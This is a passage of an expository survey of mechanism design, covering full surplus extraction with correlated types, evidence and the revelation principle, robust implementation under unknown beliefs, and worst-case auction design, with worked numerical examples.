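Convex independence is the requirement that no type's belief be a weighted average of the others'. In symbols, no type θi has weights λ(θ′i) ≥ 0 on his other types, adding up to 1, such that

p(θ−i | θi) = Σ λ(θ′i) p(θ−i | θ′i) for every θ−i.

Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, state the theorem for buyers who have private values, have finitely many types, and value money equally at every level of wealth. A Bayesian mechanism can extract all the surplus if and only if convex independence holds for every type of every buyer. McAfee and Reny (1992) extended the result to a continuum of types, where the planner can come as close to full extraction as she likes.

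The "only if" means that without convex independence extraction fails for some payoffs, though it may succeed for others. Suppose a seller faces one buyer and can make the price depend on a signal, high or low, that both will see later. The buyer's value is 0, v or 1, and these three types think the signal will be low with probability 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. Because the middle belief is the average of the other two, a price schedule with an expected price of v for the middle type has expected prices for the other two types that average v. Extraction fails if either of them expects to pay less than his own value under that schedule. Their values average 1/2, so v must be at least 1/2. Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo prove the general version in *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*: the seller can extract everything if and only if some convex function of beliefs equals minus the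 buyer's value at each type's belief. In the example, such a function exists when v is at least 1/2.

They also show that if the seller insists on ex post incentive compatibility, all types must face the same price schedule, because a buyer who always gets the object would otherwise report whichever type pays least once the signal is known. The convex function must then be linear, and in the three-type case only v = 1/2 satisfies this. With n types, the best Bayesian mechanism can earn at least (n + 1)/4 times as much as the best ex post one. The equivalence between Bayesian and dominant-strategy mechanisms, which holds in many settings with independent types, can therefore fail badly when types are correlated.

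The same difference separates Cremer and McLean's two conditions. A dominant-strategy mechanism has to work with one bet for all of an agent's types, and it can always do so if their beliefs are linearly independent, meaning that no belief is any linear combination of the others, even with negative weights. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) contains an example that falls between the two conditions. Each of two players receives one of four signals, and his signal determines how likely he thinks each of the other's signals is:

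| Own signal | Other has 1 | Other has 2 | Other has 3 | Other has 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Rows 1 and 3 have the same sum as rows 2 and 4, so linear independence fails. A single bet could collect amounts v1 to v4 from the four types only if v1 + v3 = v2 + v4. But the four beliefs are the corners of a parallelogram, and no corner is a weighted average of the other three, so convex independence holds. A planner who offers a separate bet with each report can therefore collect any amounts.

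### What the bets assume

Full extraction would make private information almost irrelevant, since a planner could do whatever she would have done if she had seen the types. McAfee and Reny thought that results like theirs "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". Few economists believe that sellers in real auctions extract all of the buyers' surplus, and most of the discussion since 1988 has been about which of the result's assumptions fails in practice.

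One candidate is the size of the payments. Suppose each agent in the footbridge example thinks that the other shares his type with probability 0.51 instead of 2/3. The planner can still extract all the surplus, but the bet must pay a low type about 12.5 or cost him about 13, although the bridge is worth at most 1 to anyone. The stakes grow without limit as the types approach independence. Neeman reports a result by Jacques Robert that the seller's profit changes continuously with the prior if bidders have limited liability (a cap on what they can lose). Bidders keep some surplus when types are independent, so they must also keep some when types are nearly independent.

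Correlated signals can help a principal even when the agent's losses are capped. Danau and Vinella study a principal who hires an agent with limited liability and can condition his pay on a signal correlated with his type. They identify conditions under which she achieves the outcome she would choose with full information. In some cases where she can't, she distorts how much the agent produces but still leaves him no surplus from his private information.

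The agents must also be unable to back out of the bet. A low type who accepts it expects to break even, but a third of the time he owes 4/3 for a bridge he does not want, and he would leave if he could. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is impossible in general when agents can withdraw after learning the outcome. Even so, a seller who has a signal about the buyer's value can earn much more by hiding it until the buyer has reported. Fu, Liaw, Lu and Tang proved that her revenue can be arbitrarily many times that of a seller whose buyer sees the signal.

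Risk aversion has a similar effect to limited liability. Someone who cares only about his average payment would take a fair bet without compensation, but a risk-averse low type would want compensation for a gamble between winning 2/3 and losing 4/3, and much more for one with stakes of 13. Robert's continuity result covers risk-averse bidders too. When types are strongly correlated, the necessary bets are small, and the planner may lose little by compensating agents for them.

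The bets are also vulnerable to collusion. When the planner pays k to each of two agents who both report low, two high types who both lie get 2/3 each and no bridge, whereas they would get nothing by telling the truth. They don't need an agreement to do this, because if each expects the other to report low whatever his type, reporting low is his best reply. The dominant-strategy version removes this bad equilibrium for agents who play their dominant strategies, but two high types who agree to lie would still get 2/3 each instead of −1/3. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort found that when agents can form coalitions, the outcome again varies continuously with the prior, so full extraction fails near independence.

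*Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) shows that extraction also fails if payments can depend only on bids, as in the most popular auctions. Laura Doval and Alex Smolin find that it fails when a planner uses the same mechanism repeatedly.

Finally, the planner must know the agents' beliefs to set the odds. Albert and colleagues report that with even slight uncertainty about those beliefs, the seller's best mechanism can do no better than a take-it-or-leave-it price. One response is to use data to set the odds. Hu Fu and others have studied a seller who knows only a set of candidate distributions but has samples from the true one. The seller's goal is to extract the full surplus whichever candidate is correct.

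### When beliefs do not reveal preferences

Neeman argues that extraction would fail even with risk-neutral agents, unlimited payments, no collusion and a known prior. The bets reveal an agent's beliefs, but they reveal how much he values the bridge only if types with the same beliefs also have the same value. In the model Cremer and McLean used, an agent derives his beliefs from his own value by Bayes' rule, so different values almost always come with different beliefs.

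Neeman adds a third type to the footbridge example, who has the high type's beliefs but the low type's value of 0. Suppose the third type is as common as the high type. Both then think the other agent is low with probability 1/5, third with probability 2/5 and high with probability 2/5. The third type can refuse to take part, so the planner can't charge him anything on average. A high type who reports that he is the third type has the same beliefs, so he also expects to pay nothing, and he gets the bridge whenever the other agent is high. The planner therefore has to leave the high type an average gain of at least 2/5. An agent is high with probability 5/14, so if the planner always builds when she should, the two agents together pay at most 0.43 on average, which is less than the bridge's average cost of 0.51.

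The best mechanism still uses bets to find out what the agents believe. If only one of them has the high type's beliefs, the planner asks him to decide whether to build the bridge at his own expense, and he decides correctly. If both have those beliefs, their values are independent given those beliefs, and each hopes the other will pay. The loss is small if the third type is rare. Neeman proves that under a common prior, agents' preferences are always independent of one another once everybody's beliefs are known. When many agents share the cost and their beliefs don't reveal their values, almost nobody's report affects the decision by much, so almost everybody can claim a value of 0. As the group grows, the probability that a voluntary mechanism provides the good falls to zero, even if the average value is far above the cost per person.

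Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, ask how common the priors that permit full extraction are. Cremer and McLean had found that almost every prior permits it if each agent has some fixed, finite number of types. But a planner who is unsure which of two priors describes the agents should also consider mixtures of the two, and a mixture can have more types than either. If beliefs determine preferences under one prior but not under the other, every mixture still contains the second prior's types who share beliefs but differ in value, however little weight it puts on them, and so rules out full extraction. Heifetz and Neeman conclude that in any family of priors that includes all mixtures of its members and at least one prior that rules out full extraction, the priors that permit it are negligible, in a sense that generalises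 having zero volume.

Other economists judge how common a property is topologically, by which priors lie close to one another, and get the opposite answer. *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction* (Chen and Xiong, 2013) shows that priors permitting extraction are typical in this sense. Gizatulina and Hellwig reach a similar conclusion for a stricter kind of extraction, in which the planner takes nearly all the surplus from every type, not just on average, and doesn't need to be able to exclude individual agents. They also argue that families of priors closed under mixing are more special than they look.

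The two sides' results are compatible because favourable and unfavourable priors lie arbitrarily close together. Adding a tiny chance that an agent's value differs from the one his beliefs suggest turns a favourable prior into an unfavourable one. Conversely, if two types share the same beliefs, making those beliefs slightly different lets a planner separate the types with a bet. But the bet must be enormous, for the same reason as when types are nearly independent, so the topological result gives a planner little practical help. Gizatulina and Hellwig agree that full extraction is unlikely in the real world, because they think a planner would hardly ever know the agents' beliefs precisely enough.

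### Types who can prove something

A planner can also check a report by asking for proof. In the running example, she settles for y at (A1, B2) only to stop B1 from claiming to be B2. Suppose B2 hates z because of an allergy and has a medical certificate, which B1 can't get. The planner can now choose x at (A1, B2) if Bob shows the certificate. B1 can no longer pose as B2, and B2 would only hurt himself by hiding it, since he would then get z whenever Ann is A2. The average total payoff rises from 5 to 5.5, as it did with transfers, but no money changes hands.

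A document proving that Bob is B1 would not help, because B1 is the type who wants to pass for the other and would withhold it.

The certificate also shrinks the consistent set more reliably than an ordinary report does. When Bob shows it, the planner can rule out B1 whatever strategies the agents follow, because B1 could not have shown it.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, represented evidence by letting the messages that an agent can send depend on his true type. Each type θ has a set M(θ) of types he can claim to be, which always includes θ itself. They found that the revelation principle can then fail. In their example, an agent has one of three types, and everybody wants a prize that the planner would like to give only to types 2 and 3:

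| True type | Messages he can send | Planner wants him to get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | nothing |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | the prize |
| 3 | 3 | the prize |

The planner can give the prize only to types 2 and 3 by awarding it only for message 3, which they can send and type 1 can't. This mechanism isn't truthful, because type 2 gets the prize by claiming to be type 3. To get type 2 to report honestly, the planner would have to reward message 2 as well, and then type 1 would send it. So no truthful mechanism of this kind gives the prize only to types 2 and 3.

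The proof of the revelation principle fails at the step that assumes a liar could have made the same move himself. A planner who plays the original game on the agent's behalf sends message 3 for anyone who reports type 2. If type 1 reports type 2, he benefits from a message he could not have sent.

The proof works again if the message sets satisfy what Green and Laffont call the nested range condition. If type θ can claim to be θ′, and type θ′ can claim to be θ″, then type θ must be able to claim to be θ″ as well. In symbols,

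θ′ ∈ M(θ) implies M(θ′) ⊆ M(θ).

Any message that the planner sends for someone who claims to be θ′ is then one that the claimant could have sent himself. The condition holds when people are asked to put their cash on the table, because someone with 20 dollars can show any amount that someone with 10 dollars can. The three-type example violates it, because type 1 can pass for type 2 and type 2 for type 3, but type 1 can't pass for type 3. The condition also fails whenever people can get away with small exaggerations but not large ones. Green and Laffont's condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so if it fails, the revelation principle fails for some preferences and some social choice rule.

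Singh and Wittman (2001) argued that the condition may be too restrictive and studied what planners can implement without truthful reports. They also showed that partial verification combined with transfers may allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller where it would otherwise be impossible. For example, no bargaining procedure made the sale with costs of 0 or 4 and values of 1 or 5 efficient without outside money. But if a seller whose cost is 4 can prove it, the planner can set the price at 4 when he does and at 1 when he doesn't, and let the buyer accept or decline. A seller with a cost of 0 can't get the higher price, and a seller with a cost of 4 does better by showing his proof, so the object is sold exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

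### Restoring the revelation principle

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restores the revelation principle by treating the evidence an agent must present as part of the outcome. The agent can claim to be any type without proof, and the planner responds with an outcome and a demand for a particular message. In the three-type example, an agent who claims to be type 1 gets nothing and must send message 1, while an agent who claims to be type 2 or type 3 gets the prize and must send message 3. All three types now tell the truth, because type 1 can't send message 3. With outcomes redefined, the usual incentive constraints again describe everything a planner can implement, whether or not the message sets are nested.

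But the planner must be able to insist on one piece of evidence and refuse another. Strausz gives an example in which each of two types prefers the outcome meant for the other. Type 1 has documents a and c, and type 2 has documents b and c. The planner can implement the intended outcomes by demanding a from type 1 and b from type 2. If she has to accept any document, she must attach some outcome to c, and whichever outcome she chooses, one of the two types will show c to get it. A legal right to remain silent creates the same difficulty, because every type can stay silent. The problem disappears if she can attach a punishment that every type dislikes, such as a large fine, to the evidence she doesn't want. Many applications include payments and therefore allow such a fine.

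In 2007, Jesse Bull and Joel Watson studied settings where nobody can compel an agent to disclose evidence. They found that the revelation principle still holds if the evidence is normal, which means that every agent can present all his evidence at once. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) defines normality by treating each piece of evidence as the set of situations in which the agent would have it, so that showing it rules out every other situation. An agent's strongest message combines everything he holds. In the three-type example, message 2 rules out type 3, and message 3 rules out type 1. If type 2 could send both messages, he would prove his type, and the planner could reward him for it. The revelation principle fails there because he can send only one.

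When agents can't present all their evidence, it may help to question them in stages. In Bull and Watson's general procedure, agents make claims, the planner sends each agent a message, and then the agents disclose evidence. A planner with time to look at only one document can hear the claim before choosing which one to request.

Auletta, Penna and colleagues had proposed a modified nested range condition as the exact test for whether the revelation principle holds when agents can also receive payments. In *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle”* (2011), they acknowledge that Lan Yu found a mistake in this result.

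*Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) studies settings where an agent's type need not determine which documents he holds. Suppose B2 still has his certificate with probability q, independently of Ann's type. The planner can choose x at (A1, B2) when Bob shows the certificate and y when he claims to be B2 without it. B1 gains nothing by making that claim, just as under the original rule. The average total payoff is 5 + q/2, so even unreliable evidence helps the planner.

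Lying can also be possible but costly. Suppose every B2 has a certificate and B1 can forge one. With Ann's types equally likely, a forged certificate would raise B1's average payoff from 1 to 1.5, so he won't forge one if doing so lowers his payoff by more than 0.5. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) builds on research on costly misreporting that goes back to Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg (1989). It shows that a version of the revelation principle still applies when lying has a moderate cost, though the planner may then have to randomise.

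## When the planner does not know what agents believe

Under the rule f, Bob, when his type is B1, tells the truth only if he thinks A1 is at least as likely as A2. The bets that exploit correlated types depend on beliefs even more, because the planner uses those beliefs to set the odds. In 1987 Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for treating such beliefs as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. He accepted that the rules of an auction may be common knowledge among the bidders, but not that one bidder's estimate of another's preferences is.

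### Payoff types and type spaces

In Harsanyi's framework, an agent's type includes everything he privately knows. To let beliefs vary, theorists split the type into a payoff type, which contains whatever affects anyone's payoffs, and the agent's beliefs. A1, A2, B1 and B2 are payoff types, and so far each has had one fixed belief.

A type space lists every agent's possible types and gives each type a payoff type and a probability distribution over the other agents' types. Suppose Bob has three possible types. A calm B1 thinks A1 and A2 equally likely, a worried B1 gives A2 probability 0.9, and a B2 thinks A1 and A2 equally likely. Ann thinks Bob's three types are equally likely. Bob's estimate of Ann's payoff type is a first-order belief. Ann's view that Bob is worried with probability 1/3 is part of her second-order belief, and Bob's opinion about that view is part of his third-order belief.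 Each distribution covers the other agents' whole types, including their beliefs, so the type space fixes beliefs at every level.

*Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely 2004) defines a type space as naive if it has one type per payoff type and derives all beliefs from a single distribution. In the naive version of the running example, B1 thinks the odds are even, Ann is sure that he does, Bob is sure that she is sure, and so on. When values are correlated, a naive type space usually also pairs each value with a different belief, which is the assumption behind full surplus extraction. Neeman's third type violates this assumption because it has the high type's beliefs and the low type's value.

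As Bergemann and Morris explain in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (2012), Harsanyi saw that assuming less common knowledge amounts to working with a larger type space. The largest is the universal type space, which combines every payoff type with every consistent hierarchy of beliefs. Even a modest enlargement can change standard results. Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris study auctions in which each bidder knows his own value and sees a noisy signal of his rival's. First-price and second-price auctions then no longer earn the same average revenue, and neither format always earns more.

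### Implementing a rule on every type space

In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) show that, for a large class of problems, a planner can implement a rule on every type space, and so whatever the agents believe, if and only if the rule is ex post incentive compatible.

An ex post incentive-compatible rule is also Bayesian incentive compatible under any beliefs, so a planner using such a rule can ask agents only for their payoff types and ignore their beliefs.

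For the other direction, fix an agent i and a list θ−i of payoff types for the others. Build a type space with one type per payoff type, in which every type of agent i is certain that the others' payoff types are θ−i. Suppose some mechanism has an equilibrium on this type space that gives f at every profile. Type θi then expects f(θi, θ−i). If he copied the move of θ′i, he would expect f(θ′i, θ−i). He can't gain by copying in equilibrium, so

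ui(f(θi, θ−i), θ) ≥ ui(f(θ′i, θ−i), θ),

which is the ex post constraint at that profile. Repeating the argument for every agent and every list θ−i gives all the constraints.

If an ex post constraint fails, an agent who is nearly certain of the other's type also gains from lying, so a rule can also fail under a common prior with independent types. The rule f violates an ex post constraint at (A2, B1), and it fails under any independent prior that makes A2 more likely than A1. Learning the prior and designing a mechanism for it doesn't help the planner, because no mechanism without transfers implements f on that type space.

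With private values, the ex post constraints are the same as the dominant-strategy constraints, so the only rules that can be implemented on every type space are those that make truth-telling a dominant strategy. The efficient rule for Ann and Bob, with a payment of one unit from Ann, is an example.

The theorem applies to what Bergemann and Morris call separable environments. In these environments, the outcome has a common part, which the planner's goal fixes at every type profile, and a private part for each agent, which she may choose without regard to the others' private parts. Examples include a single-valued social choice rule and a rule that fixes the decision at each type profile but leaves payments unrestricted.

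The case with payments needs an extra step, since the planner may use different payments on different type spaces. For each agent i and each list θ−i, the argument above yields payments that make truth-telling optimal for agent i when the others' payoff types are θ−i. His ex post constraints involve only his own payments, so the planner can combine these payments into one schedule. But the payments for different agents come from different type spaces, so they need not sum to zero. If the budget must balance, there may be no schedule that satisfies the ex post constraints, even though the planner could succeed on each type space separately. The equivalence can also fail when the planner would accept any of several outcomes at a profile, because her choice among them can then depend on what the agents believe.

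### An auction in which bidders learn from one another

Ex post constraints leave room for useful rules when each agent's private information is a single number. Suppose n bidders each receive a signal θi between 0 and 1, and the object is worth

θi + γ Σj≠i θj

to bidder i. The weight γ measures how much the others' signals matter to him. Two bidders' values differ by (1 − γ) times the difference between their signals, so when γ is below 1 the bidder with the highest signal also has the highest value.

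The seller gives the object to the bidder who reports the highest signal and charges him what it would be worth to him if his own signal only tied with the next highest:

maxj≠i θj + γ Σj≠i θj.

Suppose three bidders have signals 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and γ = 0.6. The object is worth 1.32 to bidder 1, 1.16 to bidder 2 and 1.04 to bidder 3. Bidder 1 wins and pays 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.92, so his profit is 0.4, the gap between his signal and the next highest. His report affects whether he wins but not the price. If the others report truthfully, he wants to win exactly when his signal is the highest, so reporting truthfully is best for him at every signal profile. Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy, however, because if both rivals falsely reported 0.8, bidder 1 would win with an honest report of 0.9 and pay 1.76 for an object worth 1.32 to him.

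When γ is above 1, the efficient winner is the bidder with the lowest signal. Efficiency would then require a bidder's chance of winning to fall as his signal rises, which monotonicity rules out.

### Making every equilibrium good under every belief

The same auction has inefficient equilibria. Suppose the three signals are independent and each have mean 1/2. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 always reports 1 and the other two always report 0, so bidder 1 always wins and pays nothing. Another bidder could at best tie by reporting 1 and would pay 1.6 if he won, but even with a signal of 1 he expects the object to be worth no more than that. Chung and Ely (2019) note that auctions of this kind have many equilibria and that most of them are inefficient.

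In Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, the seller must get the right outcome in every equilibrium on every type space. This is possible only if truth is strictly better than any lie at every profile, and in the auction a small lie often costs nothing. They therefore change the auction slightly. With a small probability ε, the seller runs a lottery in which a bidder who reports r wins with probability r/n and pays

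(r²/2 + γ r S′)/n,

where S′ is the sum of the others' reports. If S is the sum of their true signals, the bidder's best report is

r = θi + γ(S − S′).

The bidder reports the true value of the object to him minus the part that the seller already counts from the others' reports. If the others understate their signals, he overstates his own to compensate. The same report is also his best one in the ordinary auction, given what he expects the others to do.

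We can now eliminate the reports that no bidder would make. The others' reports can differ from their signals by at most n − 1 in total, so any sensible report by bidder i is within γ(n − 1) of his true signal. Every bidder can work this out, so the others' total error is at most γ(n − 1)², and bidder i's report must be within (γ(n − 1))² of his signal. After k rounds of elimination, the distance is at most (γ(n − 1))^k.

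With two bidders and γ = 0.6, the successive limits are 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, and they go to zero, so only the truth survives. With three bidders the limit after one round is 1.2, which excludes nothing. In general the limits shrink to zero if

γ < 1/(n − 1).

With three bidders, the seller can make every equilibrium nearly efficient under all beliefs only if the weight γ is below 0.5. At γ = 0.6 the seller can't do this, though there is still an efficient auction in which truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium.

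No cleverer mechanism helps when γ is at or above the bound, and Bergemann and Morris show why with a particular set of beliefs. Suppose a bidder with signal θi is certain that each rival's signal is

1/2 + (1/2 − θi)/(γ(n − 1)).

With three bidders and γ = 0.6, a bidder whose signal is 0 is sure that both rivals have signals of about 0.92, and a bidder whose signal is 1 is sure that both have signals of about 0.08. Both bidders, and every bidder with a signal in between, think the object is worth 1.1 to them. All types then have the same preferences, so no mechanism can give them different incentives, however many extra messages it allows.

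No common prior could produce these beliefs, however. The bidder with signal 1 is certain that his rivals have signal 0.08, but a bidder with signal 0.08 is certain that his rivals have signals of about 0.85. In a separate 2008 paper, Bergemann and Morris studied what changes if the planner assumes that some common prior exists but doesn't know which one.

Their case is a public good, such as a park whose size the planner must choose. Each unit of size is worth θi + γ Σ θj to agent i, and the best report follows the same formula as in the lottery, with S − S′ replaced by its expected value. Let di be the amount by which agent i overstates his signal. In equilibrium di equals −γ times the expected sum of the others' overstatements. Multiply both sides by di, average over the prior and add up across agents. Then the average of

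(1 − γ) Σ di² + γ (Σ di)²

must be zero. (The limits on reports, 0 and 1, turn this into "at most zero".) For γ between 0 and 1 neither term can be negative, so every di is zero, and truth is the only equilibrium. The bound 1/(n − 1) is therefore the price of allowing agents to hold beliefs that no shared prior could justify.

When agents have identical interests, γ = 1. Any efficient rule is then ex post incentive compatible, since nobody wants to mislead people who share his goal, yet robust implementation fails even with two agents. With private values, γ = 0 and the bound always holds. If agents put different weights on different people's signals, but each agent's weights add up to the same total, that total must be below 1. In the general linear model, the matrix of the weights' absolute values must have its largest eigenvalue below 1. Bergemann and Morris also derive such weights from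 noisy information about a value that is partly common to everyone. An agent puts little weight on the others' signals when the common part varies little or when his own signal is precise.

In this model, Bayesian monotonicity, the standard condition for full implementation, becomes the bound when the planner requires it on every type space.

### Signals with more than one dimension

A bidder for an oil field may know something about both the size of the reserve and the cost of drilling, so the bidder's signal has two dimensions. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) studies settings with multidimensional signals, interdependent values and payments. It shows that, for almost all valuation functions, the only deterministic rules that are ex post incentive compatible choose the same alternative whatever the agents report.

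With two agents and two alternatives, a and b, the reason is geometric. Let vi(θ) be how much more agent i values a than b. Agent i's payment can depend on the alternative and on the other agent's report, but otherwise not on his own, or he would choose the cheapest report that leads to the same alternative. So he faces an extra charge τi for a, which depends only on the other's signal. A rule that sometimes chooses a and sometimes b has a border between the two regions, and on that border both agents must be exactly indifferent:

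v1(θ1, θ2) = τ1(θ2) and v2(θ1, θ2) = τ2(θ1).

If we hold agent 2's signal fixed and move along the border by raising one of agent 1's two numbers and lowering the other, both agents stay indifferent, so neither v1 nor v2 − τ2 changes. One of agent 1's numbers must therefore substitute for the other at the same rate in v1 as in v2 − τ2. Both rates generally vary with agent 2's signal, but τ2 can't depend on that signal, so the same τ2 must make the rates equal along a whole curve of agent 2's signals. Almost no valuation functions allow this. When signals are single numbers, there is nothing to trade off, so the condition imposes no restriction.

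The theorem holds in almost all cases, but some of the exceptions are important. In the model of Jehiel and colleagues, agents generally care about the whole outcome, including what others receive. The theorem does not cover bidders for a private object who do not care who else gets it, and Bikhchandani (2006) constructed ex post mechanisms for such bidders that respond to multidimensional reports. It also does not cover additively separable payoffs. If v1 and v2 are each a function of agent 1's signal plus a function of agent 2's, the rates no longer vary with the other agent's signal, and a suitable charge exists.

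Without payments, an ex post implementable rule may have to be constant even when signals are one-dimensional. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, consider two agents who choose between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one worth θi + βθj to agent i, where signals lie between −1 and 1. Suppose β = 1/2. At signals (−0.2, 0.6) both agents prefer the risky option. At (−0.2, 0.2) agent 2 still prefers it, but agent 1 prefers the safe one. Only agent 2's signal differs between these profiles, so the rule must choose the same option at both. Otherwise, agent 2 could get the risky option at both by misreporting at one. At (−0.6, 0.2) both agents prefer the safe option. Agent 1 also prefers it at (−0.2, 0.2), and only his signal differs between these two profiles, so the rule must again choose the same option at both. Links like these connect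 every part of the signal space, so the rule must be constant.

The argument works for every β strictly between 0 and 1. Even dictatorship fails, since a dictator who decides on his own signal would sometimes regret his choice after hearing the other agent's. When β is 0 or 1, the argument no longer applies, and a rule that picks the risky option only when both agents prefer it is ex post incentive compatible. Committees that vote without payments usually lie between these extremes, so Feng and colleagues expect real votes to depend on what members believe about one another's information.

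A planner who finds ex post incentive compatibility too demanding could settle for posterior implementation, which requires that no agent regret his report after learning only what the mechanism reveals.

### A seller who prepares for the worst beliefs

Bergemann and Morris's theorem concerns a planner who wants a particular outcome for each payoff type. For a seller who wants revenue, by contrast, the best auction usually depends on the bidders' beliefs. Chung and Ely explain why a seller who does not know those beliefs might use a simple dominant-strategy auction instead of asking bidders about them.

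In their example the seller knows how often each pair of values occurs:

| | Bidder 1's value is 4 | Bidder 1's value is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2's value is 11 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bidder 2's value is 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The best dominant-strategy auction offers the object to bidder 2 for 11 and, if he declines, to bidder 1 for 9. It earns 0.4 × 11 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.1 on average, whatever the bidders believe about each other. It leaves the object unsold when the values are 4 and 5.

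If the bidders' beliefs follow the table, a side bet recovers that loss. If bidder 2 claims to have the low value, he gets the object for 14 when bidder 1 reports 4, and receives 9 in cash when bidder 1 reports 9 and buys the object. A low bidder 2 thinks the two cases are equally likely and expects to break even. A high bidder 2 thinks bidder 1 has the low value with probability 3/4, so he also expects to break even on the bet and is equally willing to report his high value and pay 11. The seller earns 8.6 on average, the entire surplus.

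But suppose that a low bidder 2 actually puts the probability that bidder 1 has the high value at 2/5, and a high bidder 2 puts it at 1/2. The low bidder expects to lose 1.8 and stays away. The high bidder now expects to gain 3 from the bet and claims to be low. The seller earns 6.9, less than the simple auction guarantees.

Chung and Ely prove that this danger affects every mechanism. For some beliefs, no mechanism earns more than 7.1. In the example, this happens when each bidder thinks the rival has the high value with probability 2/5 if his own value is low and 1/4 if it is high. To sell to bidder 2 when his value is low, without tempting him to claim a low value when it is high, the seller would now have to charge him 17 when bidder 1's value is low and pay him 18 when it is high. She considers these two cases equally likely when bidder 2's value is low, so she would lose 0.5 on average.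 In general, the beliefs that limit revenue in this way give each type the average of the seller's own estimates for all types with at least as high a value.

A seller who judges mechanisms by their worst case can therefore do no better than the best dominant-strategy auction. The same is true of a seller who expects those beliefs. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a Soviet tradition, dating from 1969, that also judged rules by their worst case, using a set of possible types without probabilities. Chung and Ely's seller uses worst-case reasoning only for beliefs, because she trusts her estimate of values. Zhou (2025) compares her with a government that allocates two resources through separate programmes because it doesn't know how citizens would trade one off against the other.

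Chung and Ely's proof needs a regularity condition on the distribution of values. The condition holds, for instance, when values are affiliated (a strong form of positive correlation) and satisfy the usual hazard-rate condition. With two bidders and two values each, it is enough that each bidder's low value is below the other's high value. They also show that, for some distributions that violate regularity, no assumption about bidders' beliefs would lead a revenue-maximising seller to choose a dominant-strategy auction.

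*(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019) raises a different objection, based on side bets. If two bidders disagree about a third bidder's value, the seller can offer them a bet against each other on his report and keep a small fee. If their beliefs agree, they decline the bet and she loses nothing. This mechanism earns as much as the dominant-strategy auction in the worst case and more in others. The guarantee of 7.1 still holds, but a cautious seller has no reason to stop at the dominant-strategy auction.

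### Planners who know something about beliefs

Most planners have some information but not a full prior. Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta studied this case in 2017. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) describes their main tool, a moment condition, as common knowledge about how types arise that every agent accepts, whatever else they believe.

Suppose everyone agrees that the others' signals average 1/2, and the planner knows this and nothing more. In the public-good example, agent i's payment contains the term γ r S′, which makes his best report depend on what the others say. The planner can replace S′ by (n − 1)/2, the sum that everyone expects. The best report is then

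r = θi + γ E[S] − γ(n − 1)/2 = θi,

where E[S] is what agent i expects the others' signals to add up to. Truth is now best whatever the others report, so even three agents with γ = 0.6 have only one equilibrium. In exchange, the planner relies on the average being right. If the agents actually expected an average of 0.6, each would overstate his signal by 0.12, whereas truthful reporting under the original payments would have been an equilibrium regardless.

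Makihara relies on what agents know about their neighbours instead. A principal who cannot use transfers wants to give a good to the person who values it most. Everyone benefits somewhat when the recipient has a high value, and each agent sees the values of his neighbours in a network. A mechanism in which truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium and the right person gets the good exists if and only if everyone has at least one neighbour. To get the efficient outcome under every belief and in every equilibrium, the principal needs at least two agents who are connected to everybody. When their reports disagree, she can withhold just enough of the good that the one with the lower value concedes and the other doesn't. If she can rule out weakly dominated strategies, one such agent is enough.

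A contract that works under any beliefs can still fail if agents coordinate. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) studies a principal who hires two workers, each a beginner or an expert. She wants to pay experts more and give them the delicate task, and to split the tasks between workers of equal skill. If she asks the workers for their types, honesty is a dominant strategy, so the contract works under any beliefs. But a beginner is indifferent between the two reports, whatever the other worker says, because the higher salary exactly makes up for the harder work. Two beginners who both claim to be experts get 4 each instead of 2, and an expert also gains if the beginner he works with claims to be an expert.

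The principal can't remove this equilibrium with a better contract. Adapting a 1985 result by Rafael Repullo, Brown and colleagues show that any mechanism with an ex post equilibrium that produces the principal's rule also has one that produces the workers' favourite outcome. In such a mechanism, a beginner can make the move that the principal's equilibrium prescribes for an expert. If his co-worker does the same, no other move would give him more, since even the move meant for a beginner only matches it.

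Brown and colleagues then ran an experiment with 159 people to test whether a dislike of lying would help. Some workers chose between neutral labels, while others had to type a sentence such as "I am a beginner". When a false report was an explicit lie, beginners reported honestly more often and the principal earned more. Letting workers decline to answer, so that claiming to be an expert was no longer a dominant strategy for a beginner, had a smaller effect.

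## Ruling out equilibria the planner does not want

Under f, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but there is also another. Suppose Ann reports A2 and Bob reports B2 whatever their types. The outcome is then always y. Ann can't change it, because f picks y whenever Bob reports B2. Bob could get z by reporting B1, but both of his types prefer y. Neither gains by changing reports alone, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium. Ann's average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1 if she is A1 and from 6.5 to 4 if she is A2, while Bob still gets 1.

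Incentive compatibility doesn't exclude this equilibrium, because it compares an agent's reports only on the assumption that the others are honest.

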